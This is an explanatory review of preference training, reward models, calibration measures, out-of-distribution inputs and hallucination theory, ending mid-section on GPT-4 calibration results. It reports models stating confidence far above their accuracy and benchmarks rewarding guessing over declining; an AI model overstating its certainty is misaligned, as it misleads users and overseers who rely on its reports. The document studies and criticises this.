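# Calibration, out-of-distribution detection and reward-model behaviour in RLHF-trained language models

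## How preference training works and how confidence is measured

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these programs into chat assistants by training them further on human judgements about which answers are better. This step is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or more plainly, preference training. The resulting assistants write fluently and often sound confident, even when they are wrong. Users therefore need to know what they can infer from an assistant's confident tone.

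People could tell little from a model's explanation about whether its answer was right in the best-known experiments on the question, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024). Participants saw a question and the explanation a model had written for its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old. Given one right answer and one wrong one, participants rated the right one higher about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

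Most of the usable signal inside those models therefore never reached the reader, partly because of how the models worded their answers. The researchers collected ratings of explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal probability. In that filtered set, people's confidence tracked the correctness of the answers noticeably better. The filtering simulated an honest model, and it did not make people's own answers to the questions more accurate. How a model words its answers depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

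### From text prediction to a chat model

Training begins with text prediction. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. For example, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a base model that continues a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

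Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It keeps the same prediction objective but uses example conversations. The developer usually computes the loss only on the reply tokens, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. This stage still trains the model to imitate one particular text, so it carries no information about which of two decent answers is better.

Preference data comes from people who compare answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how Anthropic collected these comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one, or the more harmful one when their job was to provoke bad behaviour. The first batch held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness. The researchers told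 workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A comparison records which reply a reader liked, so it reflects truth only as far as the reader could recognise it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research showing that people also tend to prefer answers that sound more certain.

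The developer then fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is normally a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a prediction about human choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred; if one scores 2 points higher, it gives that answer an 88% chance. Training minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. With a difference of 2, the penalty is about 0.13 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and about 2.13 if they chose the other. The penalty is much larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones.

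The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a single score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and two terrible answers can differ by as much as two excellent ones. The output is the probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other, not the probability that the answer is correct. To check whether these preference probabilities were accurate, Bai and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by score difference and measured how often people had chosen the higher-scoring reply. Reward models trained on helpfulness data alone matched the formula very well, while those trained on the mixture of helpful and harmless data were slightly under-confident.

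In the last stage the reward model stands in for the human judges. The language model, now called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Since the reward model is only a stand-in, developers often add a charge for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = r − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

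KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is calculated by dividing an answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging over many answers written by the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical, and an answer that has become ten times as probable contributes about 2.3. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence, and therefore how far the model's probabilities can move from those of the starting model.

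In practice, the penalty is modest or absent. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 on the score scale. A difference of 0.1 shifts a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues suspected the penalty was unnecessary, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models later dropped it. This weakens any argument about confidence that relies on the penalty.

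Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same penalised objective but trains the policy directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

Developers now combine all of these methods. Lambert describes a family of 2026 recipes in which a developer trains a set of specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trains a single final model to reproduce their skills. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, drew on nine specialists. A difference in calibration between a base model and the released chat model therefore reflects everything the developer did in between, and preference training may be a small part of it. Comparing copies saved just before and just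 after one stage shows the effect of that stage much more clearly.

### Where the confidence comes from

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that measuring it requires a confidence value for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer is right. The test usually provides the verdict. The confidence value can come from token probabilities, the model's stated certainty, or its behaviour, and these sources can give different values.

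Every language model produces token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, researchers read the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one. For free text, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.35. Researchers often correct for length, in this case by taking the tenth root, which brings the figure back to 0.9. The measured confidence therefore depends heavily on whether they apply this correction. A deeper problem is that the product describes one exact string of words, while a model may spread its probability over many phrasings of the same claim. One way round this is to show the model its own answer in a second prompt, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of "true", as Steyvers and colleagues did for their trivia questions.

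A high token probability does not always measure confidence that an answer is correct. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of asking GPT-4o for a random number between 1 and 10, to which it may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. No number is the correct answer, but the model's probabilities are still badly off, because a random choice would give each number a 10% chance.

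Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%" or "fairly certain". Because it is generated text, training on human preferences can change it directly, and it may not follow the rules of probability. Confidence in four mutually exclusive options should total 100%, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports average totals of roughly 135 to 243% when the user proposed the answer and 198 to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own. The totals exceeded 100% with every elicitation method tested, so the problem is not limited to poorly chosen percentages.

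A model can express uncertainty through its behaviour by hedging, declining to answer, asking for clarification or, if it has tools, deciding to look something up. It might assign its answer a probability of 0.55, write "95%" when asked for its confidence, and otherwise give the answer without hedging. Good calibration in token probabilities, stated confidence or behaviour does not guarantee good calibration in the other two. Ordinary users see only the text, so they rely on stated confidence and behaviour, while token probabilities matter more to developers and to software that can read them. A claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the signal.

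Low confidence also has more than one cause. "When did the war end?" has many defensible answers because it does not specify a war, and more training would not settle which one the user meant. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A model may also lack a fact, such as which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data or a web search would reduce it. Standard calibration measures do not distinguish between the two, although their remedies differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when a question is ambiguous and using retrieval or further training when the model lacks knowledge. For an ambiguous question, asking the user what they meant seems better than abstaining.

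Reward models have the same problem. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which set out reward modelling as a research programme, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wanted reward models to express uncertainty so that a system could defer to a human when uncertainty was high. The pairwise formula does not provide for this, because a predicted preference of 50%, which corresponds to a score difference of zero, may mean either that people are split or that the reward model was never trained on answers of this kind. Such splits are common, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

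### Scoring confidence on a hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 40 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.6, of which 30 are right. Overall accuracy is 70%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. For example, a model might give half its answers with 0.9 confidence and the other half with 0.6 confidence. If 80% of the answers in the 0.9 bin are right, the gap is 0.1. If 60% of the answers in the 0.6 bin are right, the gap is zero. ECE is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

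The Brier score doesn't require bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so lower scores are better. At 0.9 confidence, each right answer adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong answer adds 0.81. At 0.6, they add 0.16 and 0.36. With 40 right and 10 wrong answers at 0.9, and 30 right and 20 wrong at 0.6, the total is 0.4 + 8.1 + 4.8 + 7.2 = 20.5. Dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.205.

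AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The example has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which gives 2,100 pairs. In 800 of them the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, and another 1,000 are ties, so the AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62. The treatment of ties matters for a model that uses only a few confidence values. If ties counted for nothing, the same answers would score 0.38.

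The measures come apart when the model attaches different confidences to the same hundred answers.

| Confidence reported for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the example) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 (each group's true accuracy) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.285 | 0.290 | 0.62 |

A model that always reports its average accuracy, 0.7, gets a perfect ECE, but its confidence gives no useful warning of a wrong answer because it is the same for every answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant 0.6. The point also applies to a model that hedges every reply in the same words. AUROC detects the constant reporter but does not penalise the overconfidence of the model that reports 0.99 and 0.98. The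 Brier score responds to both faults, but here it is only slightly different for the constant reporter and the original model because the two groups' accuracies, 80% and 60%, are fairly close.

Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on how answers are binned. For example, a model might give 50 answers at 0.9 confidence, 40 of them correct, and 50 at 0.6, 35 of them correct. With a separate bin for each group, the first is overconfident by 0.1 and the second is underconfident by 0.1, so ECE is 0.10. With all 100 answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is zero.

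Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate that declines its least confident answers. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model had to decline 52% of its correct answers to bring errors down to 5%. At 0.85 it still lost about 28%. The loss became negligible only from about 0.95 upwards, which is higher than any method they knew of could reach on questions that depend on stored knowledge. The exact percentages depend on the assumed distributions of confidence, but good calibration alone does not let a model remove most of its errors without also withholding many correct answers.

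All three measures assume that each answer is either right or wrong, which works for trivia, mathematics and code with tests but works poorly for a two-page essay. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* argues that these measures also miss many of the failures that occur when a model acts as an agent and must repeatedly decide whether to act, check or ask for help.

Even where these measures apply, developers seldom publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their check was illustrative and may have missed isolated cases. The exception they name is the GPT-4 technical report, which documented how preference training affected calibration. Evidence on the newest commercial models therefore has to come largely from outsiders,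 who often have access only to the text the models generate.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The policy and the reward model learn from a limited sample of text. An input unlike that sample is out-of-distribution (OOD). It is near-OOD if it differs slightly and far-OOD if it differs greatly. For a reward model trained on everyday English conversation about cooking and travel, a question about gardening would be near-OOD and a page of machine code would be far-OOD.

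The vocabulary for out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes largely from image recognition. A semantic shift introduces a new category, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives a photograph of a horse. A covariate shift changes how the input looks, as when the same classifier receives a charcoal sketch of a cat. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the rule connecting them to correct answers unchanged. Papers also differ in how they separate near OOD data from far. *COOkeD* (2025) calls a dataset near if only the categories are new and far if the appearance also changes substantially, whereas *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses closeness of meaning alone. Results for "near OOD" in two papers may therefore describe different tests. Near OOD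 data is generally harder to detect because it shares so much content and style with the training data, as *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) explains.

A model can be correct on unfamiliar inputs. A good classifier, for example, should recognize a cat even when it is drawn as a sketch. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading detectors of the time relied so heavily on appearance that they could easily reject such inputs as out-of-distribution. Similarly, a language model can correctly add two long numbers that never appeared together in its training text, and it can repeat a popular misconception that appeared there thousands of times. A detector based on familiarity would flag the correct sum but miss the misconception.

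Reward models can also work on unfamiliar text. Bai and colleagues applied theirs to a public collection of conversations with other AI systems, probably quite unlike its training data, and it gave significantly lower scores to replies that annotators had marked as harmful. Almost all the comparisons used to train their reward models involved text from a model with 52 billion parameters. Training with these reward models still improved language models more than fifty times smaller, whose writing tends to be out of distribution, though some of those training runs were unstable.

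Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they were trained on, and that a reward model needs to be accurate beyond it. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the policy's answers change during training, so the reward model ends up scoring text that no human judge compared. Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution, but they suggested widening the training data, or detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person.

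Studies of out-of-distribution detectors usually report AUROC too, but in these studies it is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 by this measure and still be no better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

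## What theory predicts about confidence after preference training

Developers train a base model by reducing its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that gives "tea" probability p has an average loss of

−0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

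The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9, with a minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.7. For any other frequency, setting the derivative to zero again gives a p equal to that frequency. Training can therefore lower an overconfident model's loss by correcting its probabilities.

No model can match every frequency, because most contexts appear in its training text once or never, but calibration only requires averages over groups to match. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a single adjustment to show why training should bring these averages close. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every text the model places above some threshold by a factor s, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the model's total probability for that group minus the group's share of real text. If the model gives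 the group 0.8 and its real share is 0.7, the slope is 0.1, so a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to learn such a simple correction should end training with little difference between the two.

### Calibration over whole answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in an answer regardless of its wording. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7.

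Their central theorem is that a model's confidence matches its accuracy at every level if and only if no adjustment based on that confidence could lower its loss. This holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping answers. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Reducing the probabilities of all phrasings of its most likely answer until they total 0.6 would lower the loss by about 0.02 per question.

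The theorem does not prove that training finds these improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds the easy ones, which seems plausible but has only been partly proved. To make "Paris" less likely overall, a model has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has written anything that reveals the answer. The researchers prove that this adjustment is easy, in that a small addition to the model can make it, if the model can already estimate at each point the probability that it will end up at its most likely answer. They therefore conjecture that a base model will be calibrated wherever it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it does not know which answer is right.

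More than 650 experiments covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models answering in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. The more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others. Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step through mathematics, where a model usually cannot predict its final answer in advance. These models were underconfident. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but agreement among the samples was weak.

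Theory gives no reason to expect a model to be calibrated after preference training, although it could be. The argument for calibration depends on minimising log loss, which a policy trained on a reward no longer does. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning, which also minimises log loss, were better calibrated than the version that had then gone through DPO. The comparison covers only one model family, but it isolates one stage of training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also reports worse calibration in the instruction-tuned versions of six open models than in their base versions, though that comparison does not isolate a single stage.

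The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions.

### What the reward does to the probabilities

The penalised objective used in preference training has an exact solution, which shows where confidence would end up if training ran to completion. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for answer y, π(y) the policy's probability, and r(y) the score. The policy should maximise

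Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

while its probabilities add up to one. Adding a little probability to answer y changes this total at the rate r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. At the maximum, every answer must have the same rate, since otherwise moving probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would increase the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and rearranging, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, gives

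π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call this a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists also had the result well before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

With only two possible answers Z cancels, and the formula becomes a rule about odds, meaning the probability of one answer divided by that of the other:

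new odds = old odds × exp(score difference / β)

If β = 0.5, a score difference of 1 multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. Suppose a calibrated base model assigns probability 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to the other on each of a hundred questions, so the likelier answer is right on about 70 of them. If the reward model always scores the likelier answer 1 point higher, its odds rise from 2.33 to 17.2 and its probability from 0.7 to about 0.945. That answer is still right on only about 70 questions, so the policy is overconfident by almost 0.25.

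Whether the formula leads to overconfidence depends on how closely the reward model's scores follow correctness. Suppose the reward model instead scored the *right* answer 1 point higher every time. The right answer's probability would rise to 0.945 on the 70 questions where it was already the likelier one, and to 0.76 on the other 30. The policy's most likely answer would then be right on all 100 questions with an average confidence of about 0.89, making the policy slightly underconfident.

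Temperature scaling easily reverses some distortions. It divides every log-probability by a number T, the temperature, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which flattens the distribution when T is above 1. Suppose the reward is r(y) = 0.5 × ln π₀(y) plus a constant, where π₀ is the base model. With β = 0.5, the optimum is proportional to π₀(y) squared, so training only sharpens the distribution. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.845 and 0.155, while 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.692 and 0.308. A temperature of 2 takes the square root and restores the original probabilities exactly on every question.

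A single temperature can reduce the overall error caused by the flat 1-point bonus for the likelier answer, but it can't remove it. A temperature of 3.36 brings 0.945 back to 0.7. But the same bonus turns 0.6 into 0.917, and that temperature brings it back only to 0.67. How well a single temperature corrects a real model's confidence is therefore a clue to what its reward favoured.

When the reward reverses the order of the answers, no temperature can restore it. Suppose the base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, and the reward model scores the wrong answer 1 point higher, perhaps because it sounds more assured. The odds of the wrong answer rise from 0.67 in the base model to 4.93 in the policy, where its probability is about 0.83. Raising the temperature moves this probability towards 0.5 but never below it, so the wrong answer stays ahead.

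### Where real training departs from the optimum

These examples use a much larger β than developers do. With Anthropic's β of 0.001, a 1-point difference in score multiplies the odds by exp(1000), so the formula, taken literally, would put practically all the probability on the highest-scoring answer to every prompt. Real training almost certainly stops long before that. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the optimum. Any gain in the objective therefore reduces this divergence, but the size of the gain is not enough to work out how much divergence remains.

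Stopping early can limit the damage from a bad reward. In the example where the right answer starts with probability 0.6, the wrong answer becomes more likely once its odds have grown by a factor of 1.5. If the log-odds moved towards the optimum at a constant rate, this would happen about a fifth of the way there.

Training also uses only answers that the policy generates, so a good answer with a probability of one in a million may never receive a score. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so rewarding a confidently worded answer about cooking may change its answers about medicine.

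In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the chosen one. A reward that favours wrong answers sets the wrong target, so better optimisation makes the result worse. They also point out that their theory does not explain why the average reward in Anthropic's experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

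*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without the KL penalty (β = 0), the objective contains no reference to the base model. Nothing then ties calibration to the base model. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy in this case puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. The token probability of that answer is 1 whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. For reasoning models trained without the penalty, only the limits of training prevent this outcome.

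### Errors from clean data

A base model whose calibration is preserved, the standard used so far, can still produce many false statements, even when its training text contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how many. They define a hallucination as a plausible false statement and consider arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from any rule, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday.

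The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20% of the facts in a random sample appear exactly once, then the chance that the next fact drawn is a new one is also about 20%. Many facts seen only once are a sign that many others have not turned up yet. A model whose output resembles its source must therefore produce new statements about as often as the source does. It has no way to tell true ones from false ones, and false ones are far more numerous. With n training documents, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

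hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents, 20% of facts appear only once, and there are a million false statements for every true one. The last two terms of the bound are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so the model hallucinates at least 19% of the time. The bound is close to zero for facts that appear repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala expect these to include most published articles, whose titles appear on many web pages, so invented references need another explanation. The bound also does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

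In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) deliberately increased the miscalibration term by concentrating models' probability on well-learned facts, and hallucination fell.

Kalai and Vempala make the strong assumptions that each document contains at most one fact, that there are no prompts, and that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. The bound above also requires unseen statements to have the same expected frequency in the source. Without this last assumption, the error term grows with the amount of data until the bound becomes vacuous, which might suggest that a large enough training set could end hallucination.

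Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, closed this gap by dropping the assumption about frequencies and looking only at how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its training text. If there are a million unseen statements for every true one, there is a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of that probability falls on false statements. A model that says something new 10% of the time would hallucinate almost 10% of the time, whether or not it is calibrated. Their result is weaker when they restate the bound in terms of how much the training data leaves out, because they have to divide that quantity by roughly the number of true statements, which can make it tiny.

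Their result still treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which is unrealistic for science, where known results make some conjectures much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* by adding a frontier of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β (β here is not the KL coefficient). Among a model's statements on this frontier, the expected ratio of true to false lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per hallucination on average; at 20%, it makes one for every four. When they trained models on materials science and genomics data, raising the share of facts that appear only once produced more correct discoveries, so the facts that make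 a base model hallucinate may also allow it to make discoveries.

Kalai and colleagues extended the original result in 2025 to include prompts and the answer "I don't know". They turn the language model into a classifier that labels a text valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. They then test the classifier on an even mixture of real text and random errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

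Here δ is the calibration gap from the rescaling argument, the difference between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of real text. Generating valid text is therefore at least as hard as recognising it. Some misclassification comes from poor models. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably. Other misclassification comes from facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

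"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a bound for birthday questions that resembles Kalai and Vempala's. If 20% of the training examples are questions answered only once, and there are 100 million examples, the base model's error rate is at least 18% minus δ, where δ measures its miscalibration. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because a base model learns how often people decline to answer and will give a date where the text usually gives one.

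### Why grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance has a higher expected score than declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way and gave no credit for declining.

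OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting as little as 0.05 points per error would reverse the order.

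The remedy is to choose the penalty so that a model gains from answering only above a chosen confidence t. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs L, then answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

The expected score for answering is zero when L = p/(1 − p), so setting L = t/(1 − t) makes it positive only when confidence p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for a threshold of 0.75. A threshold of 0 gives no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

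Test designers have penalised errors for decades. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adapt to it, and doing so in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. Evaluators can then check whether the model declines to answer more often as the confidence threshold rises.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, shows how current incentives can discourage a simple safeguard. Four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

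It is harder to establish how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. Developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores, but a benchmark affects a model's behaviour only through those choices. The link is more direct in RLVR, where a right-or-wrong check can be the reward. Penalising wrong answers in that reward would make declining worthwhile when the model is unsure, and a reward based on the Brier score would also penalise misreported confidence.

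The threshold rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. The policy whose confidence rose from 0.7 to 0.945 would answer at a threshold of 0.9, although it is right only 70% of the time. Its expected score would be 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, compared with 0 for saying nothing.

### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to a model that generates text as a base model does. It compares the model's output with the frequencies of statements in real text, whereas calibration in the ordinary sense compares confidence with correctness. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title, which suggests that a developer has to choose between calibration and truthfulness. Kalai and Vempala caution against reading it to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

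Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80 people out of 100 and has no information about the other 20. Asked about one of the 20, a base model gives some date, with a probability of about 1/365 for each possibility. It is right about one time in 365, so its confidence matches its accuracy even though nearly all of these answers are wrong. If the model instead answers "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 0.5, it gives 80 correct answers and declines 20 times. Its confidence still matches its accuracy on the questions it answers, and it no longer hallucinates.

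This model does not contradict the theorems. In the example with 100 million training examples, an error rate of zero requires δ to be at least 0.18. Declining to answer is much more common in the model's output than in ordinary text, so the output no longer matches that text's statistics. Kalai and colleagues mean this mismatch when they write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". It does not justify a chat assistant stating 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time.

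Under Das and Srivastava's result, too, a model can avoid hallucination by giving no probability to new statements. It can do this by repeating known facts and otherwise answering with an "I don't know" that already appears in its training text, but then it can't be right about anything new.

Kalai and Vempala also reprint OpenAI's chart of GPT-4 becoming less calibrated after reinforcement learning, and say this is what their model suggests. The chart is weak support because it comes from a multiple-choice test, where the options are given and a language model could keep accurate probabilities without inventing anything. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the test measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their proof.

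*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates, so the trade-off is between avoiding errors and answering enough questions. To do well on both, a model needs a signal that separates what it has learned from what it is guessing. In the birthday example, the base model's probabilities provide this signal, because 50 samples would give many different dates. Preference training could erase this signal. At the optimum with β = 0.001, a reward model that scored one arbitrary date 0.01 points above the others would raise that date's probability from 1/365 to more than 0.9.

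## Token probabilities before and after preference training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, which is OpenAI's name for all the training that follows text prediction. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Its researchers sorted the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D into bins and checked how often the options in each bin were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

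OpenAI also tested the base and finished versions of GPT-4 on exams, and the two scored equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions. The later training apparently left the model's knowledge about the same, but the finished model gave its answers probabilities that were too extreme.

The ECE of 0.074 seems to be an average over all four options, which would understate the error on the option the model chooses. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to its chosen option and 0.01 to each of the others, and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence in the chosen option is 0.17 too high. Each of the other options is correct about 6.7% of the time, so its probability is about 0.057 too low. The average of the four gaps is 0.085, half the gap for the chosen option. If OpenAI averaged this way, as the description of its plot suggests, GPT-4 may have been overconfident in its answers by about 0.15.

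OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training data and methods, so nobody outside the company can tell which step caused the change.

### One temperature for three tests

Anthropic's researchers had already found similar overconfidence in their own models and a simple way to reduce it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, as long as the prompt showed the lettered options. This held even for TruthfulQA, where Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration.

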